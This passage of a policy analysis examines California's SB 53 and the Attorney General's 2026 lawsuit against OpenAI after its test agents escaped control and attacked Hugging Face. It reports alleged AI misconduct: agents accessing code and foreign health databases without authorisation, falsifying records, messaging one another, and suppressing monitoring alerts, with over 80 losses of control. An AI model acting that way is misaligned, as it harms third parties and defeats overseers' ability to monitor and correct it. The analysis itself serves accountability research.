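The proposal's main limit is that it concerns third parties. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the falsified records and the messages that agents left one another in May would not be serious incidents under this wording, though OpenAI's separate request on internal security might address some of them. The proposal, as reported, is also about monitoring. Without a duty to report as well, the state could still learn of an attack from a blog post.

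The attack fell outside the first three definitions of an incident because it didn't reach the level of harm they require. OpenAI instead attributes the gap to the law not covering models that are still in training or testing. But the definition of an incident isn't limited to released models, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. An amendment that added models in training without lowering the required level of harm would not have made the attack reportable.

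Anthropic's witness at the hearing, Kyla Guru, said that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model and that legislators might need to consider a lower computing threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that there was more to do. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack because it had several ways to bring in the state. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the earlier bill could have led to mandatory audits and further measures to prevent such incidents. Neither claim can be tested, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. Audits might well have caught the May and June warnings, but only if an auditor had happened to be looking at OpenAI's test environment in those weeks.

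Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of the law's coverage, since the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Snow told legislators that Cal OES was evaluating the thresholds and would work with them on any change, but only the Legislature can make one.

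No amendment appears to have passed. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and Pho's article of 9 September mentions no change to the law. Mission Local reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the attack.

The New York and Illinois laws could not have filled the gap in July because they do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Snow described both as very similar to SB 53. If their definitions of an incident are as close to California's as that suggests, the same argument about deception could arise in all three states, and a company whose models repeated the attack next year might not have to report it to any of them.

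## Who can check what developers disclose

An official at Cal OES told legislators that the July attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack anyway, under older, more general laws. His complaint includes a figure for how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents, which no SB 53 document had given the public.

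### Penalties under SB 53

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which a large frontier developer faces if it:

- fails to publish a required document, or to send one to the state, in a form that complies with the law;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
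- fails to comply with its own framework.

SB 53 scales the penalty by severity, up to $1 million per violation, but doesn't define severity or explain how to count violations. Suppose a company sent Cal OES no internal-use summaries for a year. The default schedule requires one every three months, so the Attorney General could count four violations and seek up to $4 million. The company could argue that it committed only one violation, which would limit the penalty to $1 million.

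The penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. It doesn't mention court orders requiring a developer to publish a missing assessment, fix a weak safeguard or stop a dangerous test.

Anyone can notice that a well-known company has published no framework, but other violations are much harder to detect. If a company doesn't report a critical safety incident, Cal OES has nothing to review. Whether a company follows its framework depends largely on what its staff do with unreleased models, which outsiders can't observe. To enforce these duties, the Attorney General mostly needs an employee, a victim or the company itself to come forward.

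### How the case against OpenAI began

Other states have also acted. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in a press release of 24 August 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company.

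Bonta announced his own investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI outside SB 53. He was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from it, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

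On 30 September California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of an investigation into incidents caused by the company's operations and models. Less than seven weeks later, Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against both the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls.

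### The laws behind the lawsuit

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) also list only the two older laws. The table compares those laws with SB 53.

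| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Attorney General must prove | One of the four kinds of violation listed above | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, from each defendant | None |
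| Other orders | None in the penalty section | Stop the practice, repay money, surrender profits | End the nuisance |
| Who else can sue | Nobody, for the penalty | Some local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property | Other public officials, and people whom the nuisance specially harms |

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not following its own framework. Some of his allegations would fit that argument, such as the one in the introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, identifies one of those policies as the Preparedness Framework, which calls for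 continuous and robust monitoring. If that framework binds OpenAI under SB 53, failing to do the monitoring would violate the law.

Bonta would avoid several difficulties by using the older laws instead of SB 53. He doesn't have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, or settle which of OpenAI's two frameworks the company must follow. He can challenge a misleading statement about OpenAI's testing even if it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. He can also ask the court to change how OpenAI works, which would probably help the public more than a fine.

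Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single serious violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

Bonta will also have to persuade the court that OpenAI endangered the public, not only Hugging Face. He argues that any product that relies on a computer system or internet connection could be at risk the next time a company loses control of its models. OpenAI could reply that a possible future attack is not a present nuisance, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

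### What the complaint made public

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua also reports an allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of them.

Both figures are allegations that no court has tested. Bonta makes his claims "on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff expects to prove later. The number also depends on what counts as losing control, a term that OpenAI's witness had told legislators has several meanings. One incident might be an agent opening a forbidden website, and another might be an attack on a government database.

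Still, the figure shows a weakness in SB 53. Because the law's definition of an incident generally requires harm, OpenAI could have lost control of its agents 80 times, reported none of the incidents to Cal OES and complied with the law. Confidential reports might then have contained no more information about the incidents than public disclosures did.

The public can't compare OpenAI's count of 80 incidents with other developers' counts either. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many test runs produced the 80 incidents, or whether Anthropic, which reported three of its own in July, would have counted the same events.

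Bonta also alleges that, in events around the July attack, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. Journalists had already reported some of this. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, cites September reports by the New York Times and the BBC about OpenAI's agents and an Australian government health database.

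The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI wrote in its public August report that a new internal alert had led its staff to connect the intrusion with their own test. Both could be true if a warning from Hugging Face prompted staff to look at the alert. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, and SB 53 gives outsiders no way to resolve it.

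*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports another allegation, based on OpenAI's own disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to the deception that SB 53 makes reportable than most of what happened in July. If it met the law's definition, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES, but the public can't find out whether OpenAI did.

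### What OpenAI allegedly withheld

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to Bonta, the company answered his subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", which described only selected incidents in general terms. Headwaters Wire quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena.

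SB 53 doesn't require companies to explain redactions in documents they give to investigators, so the public doesn't know what OpenAI removed or why. Some of the redactions may have been legitimate, since messages to outside organisations could contain victims' names or details of unfixed flaws. Bonta doesn't discuss individual redactions in his introduction.

The lawsuit gives Bonta stronger ways to get the rest. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can settle disputes over what a company must produce. The public may not benefit much, because judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive material confidential and many cases settle before trial. But a settlement could require OpenAI to publish regular figures on its incidents.

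*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions. If an automated monitor misses an event and no person is watching, the company may have no record of it to disclose.

### OpenAI's answer

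OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July. In a statement quoted by Smalley, it says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

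OpenAI has a point about transparency, since Bonta's account of the attack repeats figures that METR and Redwood Research had already published. But in the quoted statements, OpenAI doesn't dispute that it lost control of agents more than 80 times or explain why, if Bonta is right, it disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

The complaint about being singled out is also partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models and Bonta has sued neither company. But the scale of the July attack could justify starting with OpenAI, as could the safety commitments the company made to Bonta in 2025. On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, a coalition of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, also under the Unfair Competition Law.

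The groups are asking for court orders, not penalties. They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. To support this, the groups rely heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders, including a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be hard for an advocacy group.

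### Independent audits

Bonta learned of the 80 incidents because a large public attack gave him a reason to investigate, whereas an annual auditor would check without needing such a reason.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. Legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote in September 2025. The first audit would have come more than three years after the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have started audits earlier. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "very roughly" two years.

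California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. The governor's office calls them the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale counts California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to create a state-recognised system of AI auditing that includes "independent verification organizations".

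AB 1405 began in 2025 as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. SB 813 began as a bill to let the state approve private bodies that would certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers who volunteered. If the signed laws kept that design, they will improve the supply of auditors without requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to be audited. WilmerHale's advice to clients that outside audits "may become" a more important part of compliance also suggests that the laws don't require them.

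The audit duties that do exist depend on the subject and the state:

| Law | Who must have an audit | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing; the developer describes its own use of third parties |
| California SB 1119 (signed 10 September 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Child safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing |
| Illinois' frontier AI law (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Whether the developer complies with the law, with access to unredacted documents |

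California has accepted mandatory audits for chatbots that minors use, but not for catastrophic risk. SB 1119 also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue the operator. WilmerHale notes that the other AI and privacy bills it reviewed leave enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General.

Audits in Illinois will probably be the first regular check on the largest developers. Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor every agent used in its research. A reader in California can only read that promise, while an auditor in Illinois could ask for the monitoring records of a sample of agents and find that some had none. The auditor would still have to know where to look, and a company under pressure could steer a short visit towards its better-run teams.

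### What California still has to build

A November 2026 Carnegie report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues is a guide to putting "trust but verify" into practice. Companies have published frameworks and release reports, but the state's ability to verify them is limited because SB 53 gives no state office an express power to inspect a developer or test its models.

| Who | What they can read | What more they can demand | What they can do about a problem |
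|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Frameworks and release reports | Nothing | Publish criticism or complain to the Attorney General |
| Cal OES | Incident reports and internal-use summaries as well | Nothing expressly | Pass on incident reports |
| Attorney General | Employee reports, and any incident reports that Cal OES passes on | Documents, by subpoena | Sue |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company allows | Nothing | Publish findings, if the agreement permits |

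Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen the organisations and methods that evaluate models and assess companies, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could speed up progress very sharply. They add that early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information, will shape the state's approach for years.

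The OpenAI case is most relevant to incident reporting. If the figure of 80 is right, the state got it through a contested investigation, months after the attack. A duty to report every loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt, would have given the state that figure sooner. Automated research raises a different problem, because much of it would happen with models that customers never see. The state's main regular source on those models is the internal-use summary, and each company largely decides what goes in it.

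Others think mandatory disclosure is enough for now. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the first annual reports aren't due yet. Auditors would also need a standard, and researchers still disagree about how to measure catastrophic risk. Without an agreed method, an auditor might simply approve a company's own description of its work, which could mislead the public more than having no audit. Some in the industry want even less regulation. WilmerHale notes that executives of top AI companies met President Trump on 30 September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

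The disclosure-first argument is stronger for risk assessment than for compliance. An auditor can check whether a promised monitor was running on a given day, or whether a company counted 27 incidents or 80, without a theory of catastrophic risk. Auditors in other industries routinely do this kind of work. The gap between 27 and 80 doesn't show that mandatory disclosure fails, because SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose those incidents. Wider reporting duties would reveal more, and audits would then help show whether the reports were complete.

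Independent people to do the checking may be hard to find. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report works at OpenAI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues disclose these moves, which came after each person's work on the report. The state benefits when experts join it, but auditors would most likely come from the same small group. California could start with a simpler step than audits and give Cal OES the power to ask for the full assessment behind any summary it receives.
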